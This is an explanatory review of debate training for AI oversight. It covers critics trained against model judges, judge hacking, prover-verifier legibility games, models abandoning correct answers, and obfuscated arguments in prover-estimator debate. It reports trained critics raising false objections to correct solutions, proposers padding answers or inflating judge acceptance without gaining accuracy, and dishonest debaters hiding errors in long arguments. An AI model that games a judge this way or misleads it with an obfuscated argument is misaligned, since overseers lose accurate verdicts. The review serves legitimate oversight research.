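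A word limit affects honest critics too. If an error is subtle, 100 words may be too few to explain it to a weaker judge, so the judge may accept a wrong solution. The limit prevents critics from winning through length alone, but it doesn't make them more honest, and a short bluff can still work, as the critics of the weakened judge showed. Kenton and colleagues want a less restrictive replacement, but they expect that a critic trained on a judge like theirs will probably exploit the judge by default unless the players are restricted in some way.

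### Draws and critics that don't learn

Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws and, separately, using frozen critics, which were other models that didn't learn from the debates. Both versions performed about as well as training without a critic, or worse. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. But they describe these runs as preliminary and report the result in one sentence, without details of the draw rule or the frozen critics.

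The frozen-critic result matters because a critic that never trains can't learn new ways to fool the judge. The result also appears to conflict with Gould and colleagues' findings. For each question, they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and selected among them by a judge's scores. On programming problems and formal proofs, adding a critic reduced the damage done by exploiting the judge. Choosing the critiques that worked best on the judge, rather than random ones, made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy.

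The experiments may disagree because training lets a proposer learn, over thousands of problems, which errors a frozen critic tends to miss, while selecting among existing outputs doesn't. The benefit of a frozen critic could therefore fade during training. Using selection instead of training also meant that Gould and colleagues could not observe a critic developing a complaint that works on every problem. Their main analysis covered only 28 questions, and they say their results don't settle whether training the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

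### Recognising a correct answer and convincing the judge

The DeepMind critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, while the proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through. The researchers estimated this by making each player debate slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. They froze the proposer and trained new critics with rewards based on the true answers to test whether the original critic had reached the limit of its ability.

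One critic received a reward for correctly stating whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well on held-out problems. The model could therefore learn when to concede, so a lack of ability can't fully explain why concessions were rare in the debates.

Another critic earned a reward for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. It had to support correct solutions and oppose wrong ones, so conceding earned a reward whenever it helped the judge accept a correct solution. This critic improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck too closely to its initial verdict.

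The grading rule may add to the difficulty because the judge grades only the final answer. Exposing a flawed step is therefore not always enough. The judge may have to work out the right answer itself, which is much harder than confirming that one step is wrong.

These results suggest that changing only the critic's reward may not fix debate, because a critic may struggle to convince the judge of the truth even when its reward favours it. The team did not study the transcripts of these runs in detail, so it isn't clear whether the critic failed mostly on correct solutions, where it had to reassure the judge, or on wrong ones.

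### Why the two studies differ

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, hardest two levels | Similar to a harder contest |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No limit reported |
| Each critique | At most 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
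| Judge during training | Many more false rejections | Verdicts tracked the truth for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the worse result of Wells and colleagues to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of MATH and judge most solutions to it, so there was little left to learn. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model artificially by cutting its reasoning short. (A token is a word or part of a word, so 768 tokens come to perhaps 500 words.)

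This explanation is plausible because a critic that rarely sees a wrong solution gets little practice at finding errors. If 90 out of 100 solutions are correct, a critic can win with a valid objection at most 10 times, compared with 25 times if 75 are correct. Any other win has to come from a false objection.

But the studies also differ in critique length, and DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that length matters at least as much. Critics in those runs also overwhelmed the judge once they could write freely, even though the problems were harder and the model was more capable. The critics that Wells and colleagues trained could write over three times as much per speech as DeepMind's longest limit allowed, and they had two speeches in one format. Nobody has yet tested the effect of length by repeating the Qwen experiment with 100-word critiques.

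Speaking last can't explain the difference by itself. In the main DeepMind experiment, the critic also spoke last, and the judge still performed well. But the critic spoke only once in that format, so it couldn't agree first and attack later.

DeepMind's judge may also have rejected more correct solutions than the published measure suggests. Kenton and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which can rise while the judge rejects more correct answers, as it did in the earlier example of 100 invented answers. A stable coefficient therefore doesn't rule out an increase in these rejections.

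Both studies support the finding that a critic rewarded for rejections will learn to object to correct solutions, even if its prompt asks for honesty. This happened with different models, judges and problems. Wells and colleagues had hoped for a positive result, so they are unlikely to have been looking for this one.

How well debate compares with other training methods is much less certain. Wells and colleagues report only one run of each method, with a single random seed, and they had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy. They say their other experiments were consistent with these results, but they don't claim that either method is better. They estimate that running four methods three times each would cost about $3,000. DeepMind's four debate runs are stronger evidence that debate reduces reward hacking, but they combine different word limits and one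 different prompt, and the comparison with true answers still depends on one run.

Both teams also used only mathematics problems with known final answers. On these problems, a capable judge can refute a false objection by redoing the calculation, as the judge did with the geometric sequence. A judge assessing a research plan or a summary of a long document may have no calculation to redo. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to recognise in such cases, and neither study measured how often a trained critic would persuade a judge with such arguments.

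## Whether honest solutions are distorted

The critics in both training studies learned to attack correct solutions, but the proposers still became more accurate. This happened even as the judge used by Wells and colleagues rejected more and more correct solutions. Accuracy can improve under these conditions because training compares a proposer's solutions with one another, so the judge doesn't have to accept most of the correct ones. The same comparison can also change how a proposer writes its correct solutions. If a model is allowed to revise its answer, a false critique may lead it to abandon a correct one.

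### Learning from a judge that rejects most correct answers

Suppose a proposer writes several solutions to one problem. Each earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, and training makes the solutions that beat the average more likely. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a the probability P(accept | correct), and b the probability P(accept | wrong). The average reward is pa + (1 − p)b, so a correct solution beats the average by

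a − [pa + (1 − p)b] = (1 − p)(a − b).

If a fraction p of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts a fraction a of correct solutions and b of wrong ones, a wrong solution scores p(a − b) below the average. The direction of learning therefore depends only on whether a is larger than b. When half the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones gives correct solutions an advantage of 0.10 over the average. A judge that accepts 90% and 70% gives them the same advantage, even though it rejects only 10% of correct solutions rather than 70%.

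A critic can lower both a and b and still help if it lowers b by more. An objection that fits every solution lowers a by more. If such an objection makes the judge reject four-fifths of the solutions it would otherwise have accepted, a falls from 0.90 to 0.18 and b falls from 0.70 to 0.14, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04.

As both probabilities approach zero, the rewards provide little training signal. With a = 0.03 and b = 0.01, and half the solutions correct, the judge rejects every solution in a group of eight about 85% of the time, so the rewards are identical and don't favour any solution over another. With a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, this happens only about 17% of the time. A judge that accepts nearly everything causes the same problem.

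The difference also has to exist between solutions to the *same* problem. Suppose a proposer attempts two problems equally often, solving the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of solutions to the easy problem and 20% of solutions to the hard one, whether or not they are correct. Pooled over both problems, it accepts 74% of correct solutions and 26% of wrong ones, which looks like good judgment. But correct solutions earn no more than wrong ones on either problem, so a method that compares solutions problem by problem gets no information about correctness. A developer should therefore calculate the difference for each problem before averaging.

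### A critic that never concedes

The best-of-n study by Gould and colleagues, from the research group Arcadia Alignment, shows that a critic can attack every correct solution and still be useful. The researchers told the critic never to concede. They tested it on ten competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selected because the proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved them at most 60% of the time.

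Stronger selection on the judge's score produced programs that were correct less often when there was no critic, but it favoured correct programs when there was one. The critic lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy, as expected if it hurts wrong programs more than correct ones. Without a critic, selecting on the judge's score still made programs correct less often even when the proposer had more room to think, to match the length of a debate.

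Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference overall, but it helped on five of the ten problems, mainly because stronger critiques were better at producing numerical counterexamples. One problem asked for the expected number of random steps needed to visit every vertex of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula from the single sample case. A weak critique used the case N = 2, M = 1 and gave the answer as 6, which matched the formula and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique gave 4 for the same case, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

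Both critiques gave the wrong value. The walk takes one step to reach the first tip and four more on average to reach the other, so the correct value is 5. The formula does fail on this case, so the judge was right to reject the program, but a miscalculation persuaded it to do so. A critic that can persuade a judge with a miscalculated value could also get a correct program rejected.

On another problem, even the strongest critiques found no failing input, and selecting for them made the chosen programs worse. A follow-up comment on the study suggests that much of the benefit of extra critiques comes from averaging the judge's scores over several critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of how well a solution withstands criticism. Looking for the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems when the proposer could reply.

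### Training with no critic

Without a critic, a judge can come to accept wrong answers almost as readily as correct ones. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on grade-school mathematics. The model wrote several answers to each question, judged them without seeing the true answer, and was trained to prefer those it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy, measured separately, stayed at about 20%.

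In one of the three runs, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. The difference between the two acceptance rates therefore fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The false rejection rate stayed at about 4%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and the judge's acceptance rate ended only about 9 points above the model's true accuracy. The judge's verdicts were at fault, since the same method with rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by about 3 points and did not inflate acceptance. The judge's false acceptance rate was 1% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, and 72% when it was told to recalculate.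 This approach needs a judge that can solve the problems, and this one could solve 93% of them when allowed to reason.

Wang (2026, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*) trained two small proposers against fixed judges in 12 combinations, and none improved average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 points. The smaller proposer, with 0.5 billion parameters, started at 33% accuracy. Trained against a 1-billion-parameter judge, it fell to 2%, while the judge came to accept practically all its answers. After the same amount of training against a 7-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy was still 33%, and acceptance had risen only from 47% to 58%. Training this proposer on the true answers brought no clear gain either, so the judge doesn't fully explain its lack of progress. The larger proposer, with 1.5 billion parameters, did gain about 5 points from training on true answers.

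Wang's experiments also show how a proposer can seem to improve more than it has. Language models usually choose each word partly at random. When the larger proposer's answers were sampled this way, their accuracy rose by 23 points after 50 training steps against a judge with 3 billion parameters. But when the model always took the most likely next word, accuracy changed by only 3.5 points, which could have been chance. Training had mostly made the model give its most likely answers more consistently. A developer who sees accuracy rise during debate training should check both ways of generating answers before concluding that the proposer can solve more problems.

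Neither study included a debate, so they show what a critic has to prevent but not how well it prevents it. The direct comparisons are the selection experiment on ten problems and the DeepMind runs described earlier. A critic kept accuracy from falling in both.

### When style earns more than correctness

Even if the judge favours correct solutions, it may favour some correct solutions over others for reasons that have nothing to do with correctness. Suppose it accepts a terse correct proof 20% of the time and a padded one, with the same mathematics and a lot of reassuring explanation, 60% of the time. Wrong proofs benefit from padding too. The numbers are invented:

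| | Terse | Padded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong proof | 5% | 45% |

Correctness adds 15 percentage points in either column, so training favours it. But padding adds 40 points in either row, so a padded wrong proof does better than a terse correct one. A proposer that can easily lengthen its proofs will probably learn to do that first. The reward will still favour padding even if the time or space it takes up makes the proposer's mathematics worse.

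The effect of style on training doesn't shrink as the proposer improves. The advantage of a correct solution over the average was (1 − p)(a − b), which goes to zero as p approaches 1. On a problem that the proposer always solves, every solution in the group is correct, so any difference in reward comes from style or chance. Easy problems can therefore still train the proposer toward a style, even though its accuracy on them is already perfect.

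A critic changes which writing styles work best for a proposer. The DeepMind critic learned to point out skipped steps, and a proposer could respond by writing those steps out, which would make its proofs longer but easier to check. A proposer might also add qualifications no reader needs to prevent quibbles over wording, and a few hundred such critiques could make its solutions tiresome to read, though correct. Limiting critiques to 150 words while leaving solutions unlimited might also encourage length, since a critic can then address only a small part of a long solution.

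Padding is only one possible distortion, and answers didn't consistently get longer. In Zhou's main experiment, the wrong answers that fooled the judge became shorter on average. With a different model, Gemma-3-12B, three of five training runs inflated the judge's acceptance rate, and in those three the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In one of Wang's combinations, answers that fooled the judge were about as long as those that didn't, but the proposer went from putting a marker before its final number in most answers during the first 50 steps to doing so in at most 2% during the next 50. The reward didn't refer to the marker, and nobody had asked the model to drop it.

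### Solutions trained to be easy to check

Rewarding correctness alone doesn't preserve a readable style either. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to solve grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

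The team then tried to train the solver to write solutions that were easier to check. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned from known answers to score solutions. The solver, called the prover, played two roles under different instructions. In the helpful role, it had to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role, wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest attempts to fool the previous one. Unlike a critic, the sneaky prover never comments on the helpful prover's solution, so an honest solution only has to look different from a convincing wrong one.

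By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the untrained model's, and the helpful prover's were considerably more accurate. But they were less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss the team calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

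Part of the loss may come from a reward designed to put style ahead of correctness. The 2024 team compared each solution's verifier score with the average for its group. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scored above average earned the difference, and a wrong one lost it. Any solution at or below the average got −1, whether or not it was correct. A correct solution slightly below average therefore got −1, while a wrong one 0.1 above average lost only 0.1. The team had also tried a reward under which a wrong solution in the helpful role could never earn more than a correct one, but the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool.

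Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to make its reasoning readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver for correctness, then stopped training it and taught a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. They penalized the translator for changing the final answer. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A prover trained by a method similar to the 2024 one was right on 22.3%.

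That last number makes the advantage look larger than it is. Kim and Lee used older and much weaker models, and their single prover had to write its proof without first working out the problem. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor accuracy. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they observed that the translations were generally shorter and better structured.

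Separating the solver from the translator is attractive for debate because a critic's complaints about presentation would affect only the translator. However, Kim and Lee trained their solver on true answers, which a developer who needs debate doesn't have. The solver would have to learn from verdicts on the translated solutions, so the judge's stylistic preferences could still influence which answers the solver learns to give. A translator may also produce a tidy proof that has little to do with how the solver found the answer.

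### Giving up a correct answer

In the debates discussed so far, the proposer's answer stays fixed once the critic speaks. For the rebuttal, Gould and colleagues instructed the proposer not to concede or change its solution. But a developer may want the proposer to improve its answer after criticism, as in *Critique-RL*. The proposer can then replace a correct answer with a wrong one, even if the judge makes no mistake.

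*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how models changed their answers to multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science after receiving a short comment. The comment could challenge the answer, ask the model to check it or express approval, but it gave no information about the question. On the biology questions, the accuracy of the large model Qwen3-max fell from 51.2% to 48.8%. It corrected wrong answers on 4.7% of all questions and abandoned right ones on 7.0%, which means it gave up roughly one in seven of its correct answers.

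In training smaller models, Xu and colleagues rewarded the change between the two answers:

- 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one
- 0.6 for keeping a right answer
- −0.1 for staying wrong
- −1.0 for turning a right answer into a wrong one

The new reward is 1.6 higher for keeping a right first answer than for losing it, and 1.1 higher for fixing a wrong first answer than for staying wrong. Under a simple reward of 1 for a right second answer, both differences would be 1. Suppose that changing the answer would always fix a wrong one and always spoil a right one. Under the simple reward, the model should change its answer if it estimates that the probability w of its first answer being wrong is above 50%. Under the new reward, it should change only if 1.1w > 1.6(1 − w), which means w is above about 59%.

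A model gets more of this reward by starting wrong and correcting itself than by being right throughout. To limit the risk that models learn to start with mistakes, Xu and colleagues direct the training mainly at the second answer. There is little sign that the models learned to do this, since first answers became slightly less accurate on all three subjects for the 4-billion-parameter model but more accurate on average for the 9-billion-parameter model.

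The table below shows the larger model's results, averaged over the three subjects. The fourth column is the third column divided by the share of first answers that were right.

| Version | Wrong to right, % of questions | Right to wrong, % of questions | Right answers abandoned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.78 | 2.68 | 5.9% | 45.40% |
| Reward for a right final answer | 3.89 | 3.72 | 8.3% | 45.03% |
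| Reward for the change, with all weights | 8.11 | 1.68 | 3.6% | 53.00% |
| Same, plus a final step | 13.54 | 4.58 | 9.8% | 55.59% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with almost no net gain. With the reward for the change, the model corrected more mistakes and gave up fewer right answers, as intended. The final step undid the reduction in right answers given up. In this step, a separately trained model reads the question and the earlier answers, reasons briefly and picks one option. Xu and colleagues present it as a way to settle on a consistent final answer, but it evidently changes many answers, and some of its corrections may come from answering the question again rather than from the comment.

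The complete system changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did, on every subject and at both model sizes. With the smaller model on chemistry, the share of questions where this happened rose from 1.5% to 6.0%. Final accuracy still rose from 53% to 61%, because the system also corrected wrong answers on 16.5% of questions. Final accuracy alone therefore does not show that the system had become less reliable at keeping correct answers.

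A trained critic would probably do more damage than these comments, which contained no argument. The critics in the last section wrote specific objections that had persuaded a judge and might also persuade a proposer. A developer who wants proposers to revise their solutions should therefore be wary of using feedback from a critic whose reward depends only on the judge's verdicts.

### Measuring changes that accuracy hides

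These studies mostly measure whether final answers are right. Kirchner and colleagues also tested human readers, and Zhou and Wang looked at the length of some answers. None of the studies reports whether correct solutions gained unnecessary qualifications or padding after training with a critic, or whether the proposer began to avoid claims that were true but hard to defend.

A developer could measure the first two changes on problems with known answers. The developer would compare the proposer's correct solutions from before and after training, using only problems it solved both times, because a better proposer also solves harder problems, which need longer solutions. Readers who don't know which version they are seeing can mark the qualifications that the mathematics doesn't require. To measure padding, they can delete whatever seems unnecessary and ask an expert whether the proof is still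 valid. The developer should repeat this with a proposer trained by the judge alone and another trained on true answers. Without those comparisons, the developer could attribute to the critic a change that any training would have caused.

A developer can also detect the incentive before training starts by writing padded versions of some correct solutions and having the judge assess both versions of each, with and without a critic. The difference in acceptance rates shows how padding affects acceptance, and the same test with correct and wrong solutions shows the effect of correctness. A difference as large as 20% against 60% would be obvious from 100 solutions of each kind, but a 5-point difference around an acceptance rate of 50% would take about 1,600 of each to detect, if the samples are independent. A test that takes less work could use the 50 solutions per problem that Arcadia Alignment's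 team generated, checking whether the correct programs the judge favours differ in length or style from the other correct programs.

The right measure of abandoned answers is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the trained critic raises a false objection. Some answers will change simply because the model tries again, so the developer also needs to ask for a second attempt without any objection and subtract the share of correct answers that become wrong in that case.

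Avoidance is harder to see because most experiments require one particular answer, so the proposer can't choose an easier claim. A suitable task would allow true answers of different strengths, such as proving the tightest upper limit it can find on how many steps a program takes. Suppose the proposer proves a limit of n log n on 60 out of 100 programs before training, but on only 35 of them afterwards. On the other 25, it now proves only the weaker limit n². Its accuracy is unchanged because both limits are true. The developer can then sample many more attempts on those 25 programs. If the stronger proof still turns up occasionally, the proposer hasn't lost the ability to find it, and training has probably taught it to make the safer claim.

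## Wrong answers whose error nobody can locate

A proposer can avoid successful attacks by making safer claims, or by defending a false claim with an argument so long that nobody can find the faulty step. In the second case, the critic may know that the answer is wrong but have no counterexample, as in the last row of the earlier table of four situations.

### Knowing that an argument fails but not where

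Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after having people debate physics questions. They call an argument obfuscated when a few flawed steps make its conclusion wrong, but the argument is too large to search and neither debater knows where the flaws are.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has some. The dishonest debater claims that it has none. If a number isn't prime, at least one of its prime factors is no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater splits the candidates up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither range contains a factor. One of these claims must be false. But a critic that could reliably tell which one could do the same again for each half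 of that range, and after about a thousand halvings it would have factored the number. No known method can do that in a practical amount of time. (Barnes and Christiano split all the candidates instead. The critic could then find a false claim in the first round, because one factor always lies below the square root and the other above it.)

Here the critic can only guess which part of the answer contains the error. In the earlier dispute about the number of primes up to 100, it could trace the error to a single number because it could count the primes in each half.

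Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to defeat debate. An honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind a primality test, so failing to find a mistake means less when finding it would require factoring. They were more worried about physics, where honest and dishonest arguments look alike. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

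They also give a general recipe, which is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, such as "a certain digit of π, which nobody has calculated, is even", and then claims both A and "if A, then F". The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. Splitting each claim in a similar way, with new 50% statements, gives four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, and each is about 99.9% likely to be true.

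Nobody would accept a physics argument that depended on the digits of π, so in a real debate the dishonest side picks subclaims that sound relevant. Each subclaim would probably be true if the dishonest side's answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. After enough rounds, the dishonest side is either defending something true or has collected several false assumptions that make its answer easy to support.

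### A thousand steps that each look right

Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, and each step is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others. The probability that every step holds is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the argument probably contains an error. Yet an objection to any particular step has a 99.9% chance of being mistaken. If a critic earned 1 for a confirmed objection and lost k for a failed one, objecting would be worthwhile only if k were below about 0.001. Almost any penalty strong enough to discourage false objections would also silence this critic.

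The judge can check steps at random, but this helps very slowly:

| Steps checked, all found correct | Probability that the whole argument holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 900 | 90% |

An honest critic can truthfully say that there is probably an error somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument of the same length, and the proposer can't refute it by defending a few steps. Unlike most false objections in the training experiments, this one doesn't point to anything in the solution that the judge could look up.

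The judge could look for other signs of dishonesty, such as an argument that differs from the debater's actual reason for believing its answer, but honest debaters may have to give such arguments too. An expert who trusts an answer because of long experience with similar cases may have to write a quite different argument that a layperson can follow. In one of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of such a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

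A judge that can't check a whole argument must either risk accepting wrong arguments or reject correct ones. Suppose there are 100 arguments of 1,000 steps each, where 50 are correct and 50 contain exactly one error that neither side can locate. The judge has time to check 20 steps of each. If it accepts every argument in which nobody has found an error, it will catch about one of the 50 wrong ones, so its false acceptance rate will be 98%. If it rejects every argument it can't check completely, its false acceptance rate will be zero, but it will also reject all 50 correct arguments.

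Both policies have bad effects in training. Under the first, correct arguments are accepted only 2 percentage points more often than wrong ones. That still pushes a proposer toward correct arguments, but a slightly more persuasive style could easily raise acceptance by more than that. Under the second, a proposer gets no reward for a long honest argument, so it will learn to give short ones, even on questions that a short argument can't settle.

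### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. The proposer, called the prover, still splits its claim into subclaims. The critic becomes an estimator, which estimates the probability that each subclaim is true and never has to identify a false one.

The 2025 preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined one of its assumptions. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it. In the corrected version, from July 2026, a debate goes like this:

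1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". The more probability the estimator gives to the prover's answer, the larger the prover's first reward.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
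4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a rule agreed in advance works out whether the original claim would then be true. If the results differ on average from the estimator's earlier probability, in the direction the prover named, the prover gains. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
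6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly. The prover gains if the estimator's probability was wrong in the direction it named.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Sometimes a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have to pick one to attack, and nine times out of ten it would pick a true one. The estimator can instead give the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%, and add that exactly one subclaim is false. These estimates are consistent because every random draw contains one false subclaim, which makes the main claim false.

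Now the prover has to show that one of the 90% estimates is wrong. Suppose it picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and the human judges the subclaim. In nine cases out of ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1. In the tenth it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high also scores zero on average. The prover hid the error so well that it can't use the error's existence to score higher.

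An estimator might also lie by giving low probabilities to true claims. This is equivalent to a spurious objection, and the prover defends against it by following the estimator's error down through the argument. Suppose the estimator gives a true claim only 20%, which is 80 points too low. If its estimates for the subclaims imply a much higher probability, the prover gains at once from the inconsistency. If they don't, at least one of those estimates must also be wrong, and the prover can pick the one with the largest error.

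The size of that error depends on the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number ρ to limit how quickly an error can shrink from one level to the next. With ρ = 4, an error of 80 points in the main claim means that some subclaim is off by at least 20 points, and some claim one level further down, where a human might judge it, is off by at least 5. To compensate, the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a 5-point error two rounds later counts as much as an 80-point error at the start.

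### Completeness and soundness

Theorists want such a protocol to be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover with a correct answer can win whatever the other side does, including raising spurious objections. They also want it to be *sound*, meaning that a prover can't do well by giving wrong answers, even by using obfuscated arguments to mislead the judge.

In this protocol, an honest prover can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times it splits a claim. It must know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up, and its argument must satisfy the limit ρ. For soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, however the prover plays, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

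(share of questions answered correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that the estimator can make smaller by using more computation. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly therefore earns little more than 80% of what it could earn by always being right.

The soundness result holds only on average over many questions. On any one question, a wrong answer may still earn more than a right one. The theorem also shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it doesn't give a way to train one. The proof constructs the estimator by gradually correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which a developer doesn't have. The upper bound on the estimator's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, q. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the prover has to split its claims into only a few subclaims per round.

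The result also requires that the estimator know roughly what the prover knows. If neither side can find the error, the estimator can give probabilities that the prover can't improve on. But if the prover planted the error and knows where it is, it can pick subclaims where it knows the estimate is wrong. A commenter raised this case under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol for non-specialists. Irving replied that the two sides are meant to be the same model or similar ones. If the prover is a much stronger or very different model, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

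### Which honest arguments fail the stability test

The limit ρ expresses an assumption called stability, under which small doubts about the individual subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong and ρ is 4, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, however the errors are related.

If 66 of 99 studies show that a drug works, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be flawed to overturn the claim that most studies show it works, so one or two bad studies don't matter. For this argument, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 studies show that the drug works, a single flawed study overturns the claim, and ρ is 50.

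When every step is necessary, as in a proof, ρ equals the number of steps. The 1,000-step argument has a ρ of 1,000 if the prover presents all the steps at once. Repeatedly splitting it in half gives a ρ of 2 per round, but reaching single steps takes ten rounds, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so splitting doesn't reduce the total.

An estimator can exploit this by claiming that exactly one step of a correct 1,000-step proof is false and giving each step a 99.9% probability of being right. The honest prover knows that every step is right, but when a human confirms one, the estimate is off by only 0.001. In a protocol set up for a ρ of 4, the prover gains far too little from that error to make up for the reward it lost when the estimator gave its answer a probability of zero.

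The protocol therefore resolves the judge's dilemma by rejecting fragile arguments, including correct ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) say this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because a question without a stable argument gets no answer instead of a false one. They add that the protocol isn't very useful if a large share of important questions go unanswered. For a proposer in training, the difference between "no answer" and "wrong" may matter little, since it loses reward for honest work either way.

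In the comments on the shorter account, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as completeness, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the 2020 post. She also pointed out that arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step, don't meet the stability requirement. She was commenting on the earlier definition of stability, but long chains of necessary steps are just as much of a problem under the corrected one.

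How much is lost depends on how often a fragile argument has a stable alternative, since the prover only has to find one. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the conclusion, because a majority of them can be right even if some are wrong. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent, because ten studies that used the same faulty instrument can all be wrong together.

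In 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is short or robust enough to verify. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write down, in a reasonable time, steps that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with the 2025 version of this protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate was about whether a particular answer was correct.

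The prover and estimator began as two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the researchers also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. A stronger commercial model judged each final claim several times, and the majority of its judgments decided the verdict. In each round, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to this model's verdicts on the subclaims. The researchers trained the prover with reinforcement learning, but only in every fifth round, so that the estimator had time to adapt.

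Neither model learned much. Guan and Hou match what they saw to the assumptions of the theory:

| Assumption | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed near 60% |
| The prover splits claims into subclaims that support them | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
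| Each side learns to respond well to the other | The prover hardly changed from the original model, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero |
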